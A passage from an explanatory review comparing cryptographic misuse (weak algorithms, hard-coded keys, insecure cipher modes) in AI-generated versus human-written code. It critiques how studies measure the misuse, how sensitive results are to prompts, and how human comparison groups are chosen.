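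No published repository comparison seems to give separate rates for weak algorithms, weak random numbers and fixed encryption keys. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which covers Python, Java and C, reports that direct security comparisons between people and AI are still narrower in scope than research on AI-generated code alone.

Alerts per 1,000 lines is a poor measure of cryptographic misuse because only a small part of most programs uses cryptography. Suppose developers write a project's encryption themselves and leave the forms and tests to a model. The human code will then have more cryptographic alerts per line, even if the model would have made the same mistakes or worse. Dividing by the number of cryptographic calls would solve this. It would also help to know how much developers changed the AI-generated code before publishing it, since a reviewer may already have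 removed the worst mistakes.

### How the choice of people and prompt affects the result

Changing the prompt affected GPT-3.5's results by more than the difference between people and models in any of these studies. On the same 100 questions, it produced 3, 42 or 68 answers without a violation, depending on the prompt. A researcher could make ChatGPT look almost as bad as the posts it was answering, or much better, by choosing how many follow-up questions to ask. The people who wrote the Stack Overflow answers had no similar chance to revise their answers, and nobody had asked most of them for a secure solution.

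The results also depend on what the task supplies. Hard-coded keys were the most common misuse in GPT-4's Java programs, but Perry and colleagues gave participants the encryption key, so nobody had a reason to hard-code one. The task still required choosing a cipher and mode, which Codex did badly. A task that asked for a complete program might have produced fixed keys in both groups.

The human groups are just as hard to compare. The Stack Overflow collections contain code from people who were stuck. The students in the Codex study produced secure encryption in six of 14 cases without help, and none of the professionals in the Copilot study produced a fully secure connection. The tasks were different, so these results don't show that students are better at cryptography. Saying that a model is better or worse than people means little without specifying which people and which task.

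The user studies also tested models that are now old. The newest model they name is GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 has since misused cryptographic APIs much less than GPT-4 on identical Java tasks. No study seems to have compared a current model with programmers on the same cryptographic tasks. Much of the material for such a study may already exist, because many of the tasks in the GPT-4 study came from earlier experiments with human programmers. If the solutions from those experiments survive, researchers could check them against the same list of misuses used for GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.
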